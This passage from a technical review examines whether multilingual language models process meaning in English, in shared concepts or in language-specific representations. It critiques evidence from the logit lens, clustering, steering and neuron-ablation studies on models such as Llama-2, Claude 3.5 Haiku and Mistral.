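- They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that registered the prompt's language with those for another language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

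The task, the word and the language can each change separately. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), patching experiments in other models also indicate that models encode language and concept separately. The evidence from Claude has some gaps. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, and part of the step from "small" to "large" runs through attention, which the method cannot trace. Anthropic also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

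To see whether sharing extends beyond opposites, the researchers ran paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with French and Chinese translations. At each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 400 features were active for the English paragraph and 400 for the French one, with 200 in common, the overlap would be 200 out of 600, or 33%. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was particularly large between Chinese and the two European languages, so shared spellings cannot explain it.

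### Why a shared concept can decode to English

Claude's circuit favors English. The shared features for largeness have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that each promote a particular word in a particular language. The features that detect English text mostly suppress other features that would inhibit the English word. The model therefore answers in English unless something redirects it.

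This arrangement would explain what the logit lens finds in other models. Because the lens skips the remaining layers, it picks up the direct connections but misses the later features that would have redirected the answer. If the direct connections favour English, the lens will decode "large" from the middle layers of a French prompt, even though the model reaches "grand" without using an English word at any step. Nobody has shown that Llama-2's English words arise this way.

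In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), the recordings and prompts given to an audio model were in English, so it had no reason to translate. Of the real words that ranked first in its middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. On a clip of music, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. This fits a concept linked to words in several languages better than it fits an internal English sentence, though a model with two dominant languages might also produce this mix by switching between them.

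### Where the two views part

The two views match on what the early and late layers do and on which language the middle layers are closest to, but they differ on whether an answer in French depends on anything specific to English.

Researchers often blur the difference between this view and the view that the middle layers work in English. Wendler and colleagues and the work on Claude both describe shared concepts, but Tamo and colleagues cite them as evidence of "English-thinking" and credit Wendler and colleagues with the multilingual workflow hypothesis. Schut and colleagues, who favour an English-centred space, instead count Wendler and colleagues' results as evidence for a language-agnostic one.

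A simple equation from Schut and colleagues makes the disagreement more precise. They suggest that a hidden state may be the sum of a part for the content and a part for the language:

h = h_concept + h_language

The English-workflow view implies that when a model answers a Dutch question, the language part in the middle layers is English, as it would be for an English question. The shared-concept view holds that the middle layers have no separate English part, but that the concept part itself is biased towards English words.

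But if every concept is shifted towards English in the same direction and by a similar amount, the shift is a constant vector, which is equivalent to adding an English part to every concept. The two descriptions then differ only in how large the English part is. Comparing the model's middle-layer representations of a Dutch question and the same question in English can help distinguish the two descriptions. The representations should be practically indistinguishable if the model has fully translated the question. If it has a biased concept space, the Dutch question should remain distinguishable while still lying closer to English words than to Dutch ones.

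### Tests that could separate them

Many of the obvious tests cannot distinguish shared concepts from English. One test looks for features that are active in several languages. But if the model translated everything into English, a feature for the English word "large" would also be active in French and Chinese, and a researcher would reasonably label it a shared concept. Another test switches off English-specific neurons during a French task. If English were the pivot, its neurons would matter in every language, so a method that looks for neurons important only to English would miss them.

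English patterns in a model's output also have several possible explanations. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) describes models whose output in other languages reflects English grammar or word senses, and *I play of the cello* (2026) cites evidence that some models prefer English word order even in languages where word order is free. A model that translated from English would show these patterns, but so would one whose concepts had formed mainly from English text or one that had too little training in the other language.

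A better test is to change what a model learns besides English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language, some of which saw as much English as the English-only models. If the shared space were English, adding a second language should leave English concepts roughly where they were. Across 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed English concepts such as "wedding dress" differently from the English-only models. These differences were larger than those between separate English-only models, and their direction depended on the second language. Both languages therefore shape the space in which a bilingual model represents English. This counts against a purely English workspace, and also against concepts that are the same whatever languages a model has learned.

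Comparing hidden states across languages is the most direct test, and Bayazit and colleagues come close to it. At each layer, they fitted one cluster per language to the hidden states of texts in that language. They then took exam questions in languages other than English and calculated which cluster the questions' hidden states most resembled. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, the logit lens still gave English a large share, but the hidden states already tended to resemble the clusters for the questions' languages.

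If the model had fully converted these questions into English, their hidden states should have fallen into the English cluster. But the test only compares hidden states with one another. French states can resemble other French states most closely even if the French and English clusters both lie near English words, so the result is compatible with concepts biased toward English. Bayazit and colleagues also measured the states halfway through each question, and a model could in principle switch to English after that point.

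The difference between the views is therefore testable if "English" means the representations that the model uses for English text. It largely disappears if "English" means any representation that lies near English words and also carries context, the target language and distinctions that English does not make. The evidence favours the shared-concept view over the claim that the middle layers hold English in the first sense, mainly because BLOOM has a shared space without a dominant language and hidden states in Llama-3.1 remain distinguishable by language. However, most of the supporting experiments use single words or short completions. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a study of how shared concept spaces develop during training, warns that these spaces may behave differently when a model reasons or writes freely.

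## The view that language identity stays present in every layer

Llama-3.1's hidden states can decode to English words and still resemble its hidden states for other texts in the question's language. According to the persistent-language view, this is normal, and the input language stays strongly present even in the middle layers. The other two views describe those layers as English or as common to all languages.

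Any model that answers in the language of the prompt must keep some information about that language in at least one hidden state at every layer. Each layer computes only from the hidden states of the layer before it, so if layer 15 erased this information at every position, layer 16 could not recover it. For example, if a model is asked in French about the main religion of Thailand, only the language of the question indicates that the answer should be "bouddhisme" rather than "Buddhism".

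The other two views can also accept that language identity is present in every layer. A model that translated the question into English would still have to store which language to translate the answer into, and Wendler and colleagues include the target language in what their concept space holds. That information could be small and stored at only a few positions in the prompt. The persistent-language view differs from the other two only if it holds that language is a large part of what the hidden states represent at every layer.

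### Sentences that cluster by language

Martins and Dunn (2026) make the most forceful case for the stronger claim in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, and their answer is "Everywhere". They studied Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, using 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens into a single vector. They then averaged these vectors over each language to get that language's centre, and checked which of the three centres each sentence was closest to. The three versions of a sentence have the same content, so in a layer that did not encode language, each version should be about equally close to all three centres.

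Instead, nearly every sentence was closest to the centre of its own language:

| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The lowest figure for any layer is 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2, well before the middle of the model. When Martins and Dunn repeated the test on transcripts of TED talks, the lowest figure was 92.1%, and in layer 8 all three languages were above 96%.

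They also trained a classifier for each layer to recognise over 200 languages from the averaged vectors, using 5,000 sentences per language. The average F1 score, which combines how often the labels are right with how many of a language's sentences they catch, was 0.91 in layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. The middle layers did about as well as the last one. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for six models and five languages, with classifiers scoring above 90% in every layer after the initial embeddings. Simple linear classifiers came within a percentage point, on average, of small neural networks, so the language information is easy to extract without a more powerful classifier.

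A classifier might be recognising an alphabet rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) raises this doubt about language-specific neurons. Martins and Dunn's scores show some of this effect. Thai, the only language in their data written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77. But the classifier still scored at least 0.93 on both Portuguese and Spanish, which share an alphabet and most of their vocabulary.

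Martins and Dunn also tested whether the vectors reflect language when spelling gives no clue to it. They collected 70 sentences that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one, then measured only the vector of the ambiguous sentence. The vector changed with the language of the preceding sentence, and changed most after French. The change was much smaller in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. So the middle layers represent the same words differently depending on the language around them.

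### How much a centre can tell

These results show that language can be recovered from every layer of this model. Martins and Dunn also conclude that language is the major factor organising the space, but that does not follow from the nearest-centre test. Each centre is an average over the same 400,000 contents, so the content cancels out and the centres differ only in language.

Suppose hidden states had three dimensions, two for content and one for language, with Portuguese at 1 and Spanish at −1. Averaging over many sentences would put the Portuguese centre at (0, 0, 1) and the Spanish centre at (0, 0, −1). Every Portuguese sentence would be closer to the Portuguese centre, so the test would give 100%. But a Portuguese sentence at (8, −6, 1) is only 2 units from its Spanish translation at (8, −6, −1), and almost 16 units from another Portuguese sentence at (−5, 3, 1), because content accounts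 for 99% of its squared length. Languages can therefore be perfectly separable in a layer where translations are still close together, as Wu and colleagues found them to be in the middle layers of larger models. Martins and Dunn accept that their results do not rule out language-neutral concepts in these layers, and suggest that all layers express language, but to different degrees.

Averaging over a whole sentence also makes language look more prominent than it is in any one hidden state. For example, if each token's hidden state is shifted 1 unit towards its own language, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 2, a single token falls on the correct side 69% of the time. The average of 25 independent tokens does so over 99% of the time, because averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.4. Wendler and colleagues read only the last token, where the model predicts the next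 word, and the language signal there could be much weaker than in the sentence average.

The centres are less reliable for kinds of text other than the one used to compute them. Martins and Dunn also compared their 70 short news sentences with the parliamentary centres. In layer 15, all 70 were closest to the French centre, even those that followed a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence. This is probably because the news sentences differed from parliamentary speeches in some other way that happened to put them closer to the French centre, not because Llama processed them all as French.

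Language identity also persists more in some models than in others. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) trained classifiers on the layers of a small version of BLOOM and found that they identified the language less accurately in the middle layers than at the end. Other model families showed a similar but weaker pattern.

### Language that is present and language that matters

A classifier can recover information that a model never uses, so Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether the information about language has any effect. At each layer, Srivastav looked for the direction that best separated two languages and pushed hidden states along it while the model was writing. The direction came from the last token of each sentence, which also avoids the problem with averaging. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, a push towards Chinese led the model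 to write 99.4% of its characters in Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same size in a random direction. Such steering changed the output language in all four model families tested.

Changing a model's activations along the direction that separates languages therefore affects its output. But in Qwen3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked well mainly in layers 17 to 23. It had less effect in the early layers, although language may be just as easy to recover from them. The experiment also concerns the language of the output. A model could use information about the input language only to choose the words of its answer, and not to work out what the answer is. Only experiments that alter content and language separately can test that.

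### Hidden states as clusters

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked whether the hidden states of other languages move into the region that a model uses for its dominant language. They studied mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion), which have 24 layers each. They ran the same 100 sentences in nine languages through both models. Both models were trained on seven of the languages, and neither was trained on Czech or Icelandic. They averaged hidden states only across the tokens within each word, so each word had its own vector.

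At every layer they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each language as a cloud of points with a centre μ and a spread Σ. It assigns a hidden state h to language T with probability

P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / Σ_L N(h; μ_L, Σ_L)

where N is the density of the cloud at h, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the languages L. Take a single dimension, with the French centre at 1, the English centre at 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A state at 1.5 is 73% French and 27% English, and a state at 2 is evenly split.

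The dominance of English over French is then the average probability of English across all the French words. English's overall dominance score is the average of this value over the other eight languages. If models converted everything into English internally, English should have a high score in the middle layers and every other language a low one.

English scored about 0.10 in the middle layers of both models. Shani and Basirat interpret such scores as meaning that each language dominates only about a tenth of the words from other languages. But if the nine languages in the mixture were indistinguishable, each would score a ninth, or 0.11, so English received no more than an equal share. Because a word's nine probabilities add up to one, the published scores also imply that the word's own language received roughly 13% at layer 5 of mGPT and 20% at layer 10 of BLOOM, which is not far above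 an equal share either.

When each word was assigned to its most probable language, between 41% and 93% of a language's words went to that language's own cluster over the middle layers (3 to 14 in mGPT and 5 to 18 in BLOOM). At most 4.8% of any other language's words went to English in mGPT, and at most 2.6% in BLOOM. In both models, clusters matched languages closely in the early layers, much less closely in the middle, and more closely again towards the end.

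This counts against internal translation into English, but it only partly supports the persistent-language view. Individual words were much harder to assign to a language than the averaged sentences in Martins and Dunn, although the two studies also used different models. Shani and Basirat themselves conclude that the middle layers form a shared space.

They also looked at which words had moved into another language's region, using the ratio

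Λ = P(S | h) / P(T | h)

where S is the word's own language and T is another one. A ratio below 0.1 means that the other language is more than ten times as probable. Most of the words that met this strict test were punctuation marks and proper names. Among English and French nouns, they were mainly loanwords and words with a common origin, such as "club" and "decade", which look alike in the two languages. More nouns and verbs appeared when Shani and Basirat relaxed the threshold. This differs from what Schut and colleagues found with the logit lens, where nouns and verbs were the words most likely to pass through English. In Shani and Basirat's strict test, the nouns that moved had mostly done so because of their form.

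This may not extend to every model. English makes up only about 30% of BLOOM's training data, so BLOOM is less likely than Llama-2 to favour it. Shani and Basirat also fitted the clusters to the same sentences they then classified, which tends to make the clusters look more distinct. The method also produced at least one implausible result. In mGPT, the mixture model placed between 15% and 35% of every other language's words in the Hindi cluster, although no one has proposed that mGPT works in Hindi. Shani and Basirat suspect that the cause is Hindi punctuation or the way the models split Hindi words. A widely spread cluster could also have this effect, because it would take in unusual words from every language.

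### Larger models and separate languages

Models that keep languages apart may fail to share knowledge between those languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this by giving multiple-choice questions to three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered reading comprehension in 122 languages, general knowledge in 15 and common sense in 10.

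At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answer choices as written in the question's language with that of their English translations. They expressed the comparison as

log [ p(choices in the question's language) / p(choices in English) ]

which is above zero when the question's own language is ahead. In the smaller models, the ratio followed the familiar curve, with English ahead only in the middle. In Gemma 2 27B, the question's language overtook English at layer 22 and stayed ahead. The larger Qwen models showed a similar tendency.

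These measurements come from the logit lens, but Lim and colleagues also looked at the hidden states directly. They took 50 questions in several languages and reduced the hidden states to two dimensions. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tight clusters by language.

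The separation seems to go with lower performance. Languages with a higher ratio, meaning that the model stayed further from English, tended to have lower accuracy and less consistency with other languages. Lim and colleagues measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the same answer choices in two languages. In the common-sense task, the correlation between the ratio and consistency was about −0.9 for all three Qwen models. In reading comprehension, it weakened from −0.4 in the smallest model to zero in the largest. The largest models may have enough capacity to store the same knowledge separately in several languages, which would make sharing less important.

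To test whether the link was causal, they averaged the difference in hidden states between English questions and the same questions in another language, then added the resulting vector at the last token of the prompt. In the smallest Gemma, this improved accuracy and made the answers more consistent with the English ones. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. The gains were smaller in large models, and in the largest Qwen, adding the vector could make the answers more consistent but less accurate.

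Anthropic found the reverse trend with size, with more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Both results can be true because the measurements differ. Anthropic counted features that are active in both languages, while Lim and colleagues measured whether a layer already favours words of one language over words of another. A larger model could share more concepts and also begin choosing French words earlier. No one has applied both measurements to the same model, so the opposite trends could also reflect a difference between Claude and the Gemma and Qwen models.

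### The same hidden states under different methods

Much of this disagreement is between methods. The logit lens shows a lot of English in the middle layers and clustering shows little, but researchers have usually applied the two methods to different models and texts. Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

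For the lenses, they avoided the labelling of single tokens. They had each layer produce short continuations of the text, as if it were the last one, and ran a language detector on those. They fitted the mixture model's clusters to separate texts. Each method then returned a probability for every candidate language at every layer, and they compared the results on four measures:

- *Entropy* is high when the probability is spread over many languages.
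- *Dominance* is the probability of the leading language.
- The *pivot rate* is the share of prompts for which the leading language is not the one the task involves.
- *Agreement* is the share of prompts for which two methods have the same leading language.

Suppose a layer is processing a French question and the mixture model returns 50% French, 30% English and 20% Turkish. The dominance is 0.5, and there is no pivot. If the logit lens returns 60% English and 40% French, the dominance is 0.6, and the prompt counts as a pivot to English. The two methods give different pivot results, even though both found a good deal of French and English in the layer.

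Bayazit and colleagues first ran the same type of test as Wendler and colleagues, in which the correct answers are known. In Llama-2, the English word often kept a high probability even when the model was translating between two other languages. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, a highly multilingual model. So the evidence for English in Llama-2 does not depend on how researchers label tokens.

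On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave far more probability to English in the second half of the layers than the mixture model did. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1 and smaller in the most multilingual ones. The tuned lens also moved probability from English to the language of the question.

The tuned lens and the mixture model can both show little English for unrelated reasons, so it would be a mistake to count them as two methods against one. Bayazit and colleagues regard the tuned lens's result as consistent with Wendler and colleagues' worry that the lens's training removes evidence of English. The mixture model has a different limitation, because it never compares hidden states with English words.

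The mixture model's results also varied between language models. In OLMo-2, which is mainly trained on English, dominance stayed high through almost all the layers, consistent with the persistent-language view. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, dominance fell sharply near the start and recovered from the middle layers onward. In Apertus, it stayed low until a late rise. The pivots in Aya-23 included a temporary increase towards English, while those in Apertus were nearly all to other languages. A model can therefore mix languages in its middle layers without English as the common language.

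Some of the numbers depend on choices that have little to do with the model, such as how many candidate languages are included. With 21 candidates instead of 9, dominance was generally lower and the pivot rate higher, because more languages shared the probability. The subject of the questions and whether a model had extra training to follow instructions mattered much less.

Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method is right, because nobody can independently observe the language of a hidden state, and it may have no language at all. Neither type of method allows for that possibility. The lens always returns a word, and the mixture model always divides 100% among its candidates. In the one-dimensional example above, a hidden state at −3 lies far from both centres, yet the mixture model would rate it more than 99.9% French because the French centre is nearer. Both types of method can be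 accurate about what they measure without showing which language, if any, the model is working in.

Even the language of the decoded words can depend on the text that researchers use to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied lenses that, like the tuned lens, must be fitted to text. They fitted one to English text and another to Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses ranked different tokens first for every prompt. When the researchers instead fitted lenses to different texts in the same language, the top token changed for at most 10% of the prompts.

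He and colleagues also split the top tokens' scores into components that several tokens share. With English and German lenses on Qwen3.5-9B, the same component contributed most to both top tokens for 81% of prompts at one layer, as if one lens returned "flower" and the other "Blume" for the same concept. They conclude that the language of the decoded tokens does not show which language the model computes in. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it is not fitted to any text. But it relies on an output matrix learned from the model's training data, which was largely English for most of these models.

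### What the language-ratio curve measures

The curve that Zhao and colleagues started from is more exposed to these problems than most of the later work because it depends on labelling one token at a time. Tamo and colleagues moved to whole words because fragments often belong to several languages. Longer outputs are also hard to label. Bafna and colleagues checked by hand how a detector labelled the intermediate layers' output during translation, and found it was right 80% of the time, even though they accepted a label if it matched the language of any word in the output. Zhao and colleagues used a different detector and discarded unreliable guesses, so their error rate may differ, but a single token gives a detector less evidence than a longer output.

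Random errors would flatten the curve without changing its shape. If a detector mistook English for another language 20% of the time, and other languages for English equally often, a layer with 90% English would appear to have 74%, and one with 10% would appear to have 26%. Errors on meaningless fragments are unlikely to be this even. English is only one of the many languages the detector can choose, so it will probably label a fragment that belongs to no language as non-English more often than as English.

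This matters most for the early layers, where the curve is supposed to show the model reading the query in its original language. Wendler and colleagues measured an entropy of about 14 bits in the first half of Llama-2's layers, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 16,000 of the 32,000 tokens. The lens still ranks one token first, but that token's lead may be tiny and unrelated to the query. Zhao and colleagues' Vicuna, which derives from Llama-2, may well behave the same way. If the detector labelled, say, 70% of randomly chosen tokens as non-English, early layers that produced only noise would appear 70% non-English, whatever language the query was in.

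If early layers decode to the input language, they should decode mainly to English when the prompt is in English. *Language Defaults Before Content* used English-to-Nynorsk prompts and found that only about half of the probability was on tokens in the Latin alphabet until layer 15, and that English function words had barely begun to appear by then. The rest of the probability can include digits and punctuation, and this was a different model from Zhao and colleagues'. Still, the early layers did not decode to recognisable English.

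In some models, the early tokens may instead repeat the input. Shani and Basirat point to evidence that the lens's top prediction in models such as BLOOM is often just the token the model has read. A French query would then decode to French in the early layers for that reason alone. Whether the early tokens are noise or repetition, they are little help in understanding how the model processes a query's meaning. Zhao and colleagues' curve also combines all languages other than English, so it cannot show whether the early tokens for a French query are French, Russian or a mixture. Plotting the same curve for English queries and separating the query's language from the others would resolve much of this uncertainty.

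The later part of the curve has better support. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, the logit lens and activation patching agreed on where the changes occurred. English and the Latin alphabet rose at layer 16, while Cyrillic and Chinese characters rose only at layer 24. Patching does not decode activations into words, so it does not share the lens's weaknesses. This makes it hard to dismiss the English in the middle layers as a measurement error, even if the methods disagree about how much of it there is. The non-English opening has no comparable support and is missing in Qwen-3-32B.

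## Switching off language-specific neurons, layer by layer

Decoded words and clusters don't show what a layer contributes to an answer. To test their workflow, Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for the neurons that a model relies on in each language and switched them off in one group of layers at a time.

### How PLND finds the neurons

Their detection method is called Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND. It scores a neuron by how much a layer's output changes without it. For a neuron N in layer i and a document c, the importance is

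Imp(N | c) = ‖ T_i∖N(h_i) − T_i(h_i) ‖₂

where h_i is what enters the layer, T_i is the layer's computation, and T_i∖N is the same computation with the neuron's weights at zero. The bars stand for the length of the difference. If removing a neuron changes a layer's output from (3, 4) to (3, 1), its importance for that document is 3.

A neuron counts as specific to French if its importance reaches a fixed threshold for every French document in the sample. With a threshold of 3, a neuron that scores 5, 4 and 6 on three documents passes, but one that scores 20, 18 and 1 fails despite its higher average. The second neuron may respond to a topic that only two of the documents share. The documents were web texts, with no labels or translations. The sample had 20,000 documents in Chinese and 180,000 in English, so an English neuron had to reach the threshold on nine times as many documents as a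 Chinese one.

Removing neurons one at a time would take a separate computation for each neuron and document. In the feed-forward network there is a shortcut. Setting column k of W_up to zero changes only the kth number of the intermediate vector h_ffn, so the output loses exactly what that number contributed:

Imp(W_up[:,k] | c) = ‖ (h_ffn · Mask[k]) W_down ‖₂

Mask[k] is a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Putting these masks into one diagonal matrix gives the scores for every column at once. For example, if h_ffn is (2, 5) and the rows of W_down are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the two neurons contribute (2, 0) and (0, 0.5). The second neuron is more active but less important because its outgoing weights are small.

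The same shortcut works for the value matrix in attention, but not for queries and keys, which affect the output only through the softmax. For these, Zhao and colleagues subtract one dimension's contribution to the match between tokens, apply softmax again, and estimate the dimension's importance from the change in the attention weights.

Under this definition, PLND counts a neuron as specific to French if it is important for processing French, even if it is also important for English. A neuron that matters for every document in every language would count as specific to all of them. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) applies a similar rule, selecting neurons that are active throughout every sentence of a language, and reports large sets that overlap between languages. It uses these sets only as a baseline.

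### Switching off all the detected neurons

Zhao and colleagues first switched off a language's neurons throughout the model, about 0.13% of all neurons, and had it summarise articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference, in the same order. The averages were:

| Model | Intact | Random neurons off | Detected neurons off |
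|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 26.6 | 26.7 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 25.8 | 25.7 | 0.21 |

Both models lost about 99% of their score and no longer produced meaningful text. Vicuna's score in Chinese went from 61.1 to zero.

The models clearly need these neurons. It is less clear that the neurons are specific to a language, because this comparison has no English scores. The random neurons are also a weak control, because PLND selects neurons with a large effect on their layer's output, while most randomly chosen neurons have little effect. A stricter control would switch off equally influential neurons that belong to another language.

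### One group of layers at a time

The stage tests do include English. Zhao and colleagues divided Vicuna's 32 layers into 8 understanding layers, 22 task-solving layers and 2 generation layers. In Mistral, the split was 6, 23 and 3. They tested understanding with XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, in English, German, Chinese and Spanish, and writing with the same summarisation task as before (XLSum). They also ran separate tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. The table gives the changes they report, in points:

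| Neurons off in | Test | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding layers | XQuAD | Vicuna | −0.5 | −7.9 |
| Understanding layers | XQuAD | Mistral | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Task-solving layers | XQuAD | Vicuna | −15.9 | −15.3 |
| Task-solving layers | XQuAD | Mistral | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Generation layers | XQuAD | Vicuna | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Generation layers | XQuAD | Mistral | −0.7 | −1.0 |
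| Generation layers | XLSum | Vicuna | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Generation layers | XLSum | Mistral | +0.3 | −1.5 |

Some of the reported drops in Vicuna's English score do not match the underlying scores, though the pattern stays the same. The score fell from 57.5 to 56.5 without the understanding neurons, a drop of 1.0 rather than 0.5, and to 40.9 without the task-solving neurons, a drop of 16.6.

As the workflow predicts, switching off language-specific neurons in the understanding layers lowered scores by seven or eight points in languages other than English and by about one point in English. Switching off random neurons in the same layers made almost no difference.

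The evidence for the generation layers is much weaker. Switching off their neurons lowered the summarisation score by about 4% in Vicuna and 6% in Mistral, compared with 99% when the neurons were off in every layer. A 3.6-point drop in Chinese accounts for more than half of Mistral's decline. Most of the 99% drop must come from neurons in earlier layers, or from losing neurons in many layers at once. Zhao and colleagues also did not run the summarisation test with only the understanding neurons off, so their result cannot show that writing depends more on the last layers than on the first.

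### How the boundaries were chosen

The layers came with no labels, so Zhao and colleagues had to decide where each stage ended. They tried several boundaries on the Chinese version of XQuAD and kept the ones that hurt Chinese most and English least. For the understanding layers, the changes were:

| Understanding layers | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, Chinese | Mistral, English | Mistral, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
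| 4 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −9.4 |
| 8 | +0.2 | −10.6 | −3.8 | −11.7 |

This chooses the boundary using the same pattern that the stage test is meant to detect, and then counts the Chinese result again in the three-language average. Leaving Chinese out gives a fairer estimate. German and Spanish lost an average of 6.4 points in both models, while English lost about 1.6 in Vicuna and 1.2 in Mistral with the same neurons switched off. The effect is therefore somewhat smaller in languages that were not used to choose the boundary, but it does not disappear.

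The position of the boundary is less certain. In Vicuna, switching off the Chinese neurons in the first six layers lowered the score by 0.4 points, and including two more layers lowered it by another ten. If understanding built up gradually over eight layers, the damage should have grown more evenly, as it did in Mistral. Most of the understanding in Vicuna may happen in layers 7 and 8, or the model may compensate for damage up to a certain point. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

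The choice of generation layers affected the conclusion even more. With two such layers in Vicuna, English rose by 0.9 points and Chinese fell by 1.4, as expected under the workflow. With four, English fell by 2.8 points and Chinese by only 0.9, the opposite of the expected pattern. XQuAD has 1,190 questions per language, so one point is about 12 questions, and differences this small are weak evidence for where a stage occurs.

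### Why English fell in the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues take the drop in all languages as evidence that the task-solving layers rely on English, but they never switched off English's own neurons. Their English score is the average of three tests, run with the German, Chinese and Spanish neurons switched off in turn. In Vicuna, the English score fell from 57.5 to 48.3 without the German neurons, to 45.0 without the Chinese ones and to 29.5 without the Spanish ones.

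Processing English depends on many of the neurons that PLND assigns to other languages. Both the English-workflow view and the shared-concept view can explain this. Neurons that process content in English, or that represent concepts common to all languages, would matter for every Spanish document, so PLND would list them as Spanish.

Mistral's results don't fit either explanation as neatly. Switching off the Chinese neurons in its task-solving layers lowered its Chinese score by 11.4 points and its English score by only 2.2. Some of these neurons must therefore matter much more to Chinese than to English, even in the layers where the model supposedly works in English. This is closer to what the persistent-language view predicts.

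Zhao and colleagues checked whether the overlapping neurons were general-purpose ones. In a reasoning test on Mistral, they spared the neurons that each language shared with English, and the average loss in other languages shrank from 8.0 to 6.1 points. When they spared only the neurons common to all languages, the loss was 7.6 points. They concluded that the shared neurons were not responsible for general reasoning. But they left the attention neurons of the task-solving layers switched on in these tests, so the results do not explain why English performance falls when those layers are damaged.

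### Neurons that fire mainly for one language

Other detection methods do require a neuron to favour some languages over others. The best known is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It applies only to feed-forward networks and counts how often each neuron is active, meaning that its value is above zero. If p_k is the share of tokens in language k that activate the neuron, and p′_k is the same number after scaling so that the values for all languages add up to one, then

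LAPE = −Σ_k p′_k log p′_k

A neuron active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of French and English tokens has an entropy of 0.28. One active on 60% of tokens in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and discard those rarely active in any language. The second neuron could count as specific to each of the three languages under PLND, but it would be excluded under LAPE.

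In the largest Llama-2, LAPE found about 23,000 language-specific neurons across seven languages. Around 7,000 were in the second layer, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each and the last four had over 1,000 each. This concentration near the model's input and output supports a division by layer more clearly than the stage tests do. The pattern differs from Zhao and colleagues' count in Mistral, where the number of feed-forward neurons selected by PLND stayed about level across the layers. The selection rule may explain part of the difference, because PLND also counts neurons that several languages share.

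To test what the neurons do, Tang and colleagues switched them off and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Without the Chinese neurons, the average for Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46, compared with 4.18 when random neurons were off. Switching off the French neurons lowered the scores for both French (from 4.19 to 2.50) and Spanish (from 3.51 to 2.29). About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same. LAPE can classify a neuron as language-specific even when several languages share it, as long as its entropy is low enough, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). The result also depends heavily on the thresholds, according to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025). Combining methods may help. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification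 in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the neurons with the most selective effects were those identified by both LAPE and a test for single-language neurons.

In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. With its Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, the model replied in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English, but it still described a climber who was excited to have reached the top. This suggests that it had understood the question but lost control of the language of its answer. Increasing the activity of language-specific neurons improved that control, raising the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

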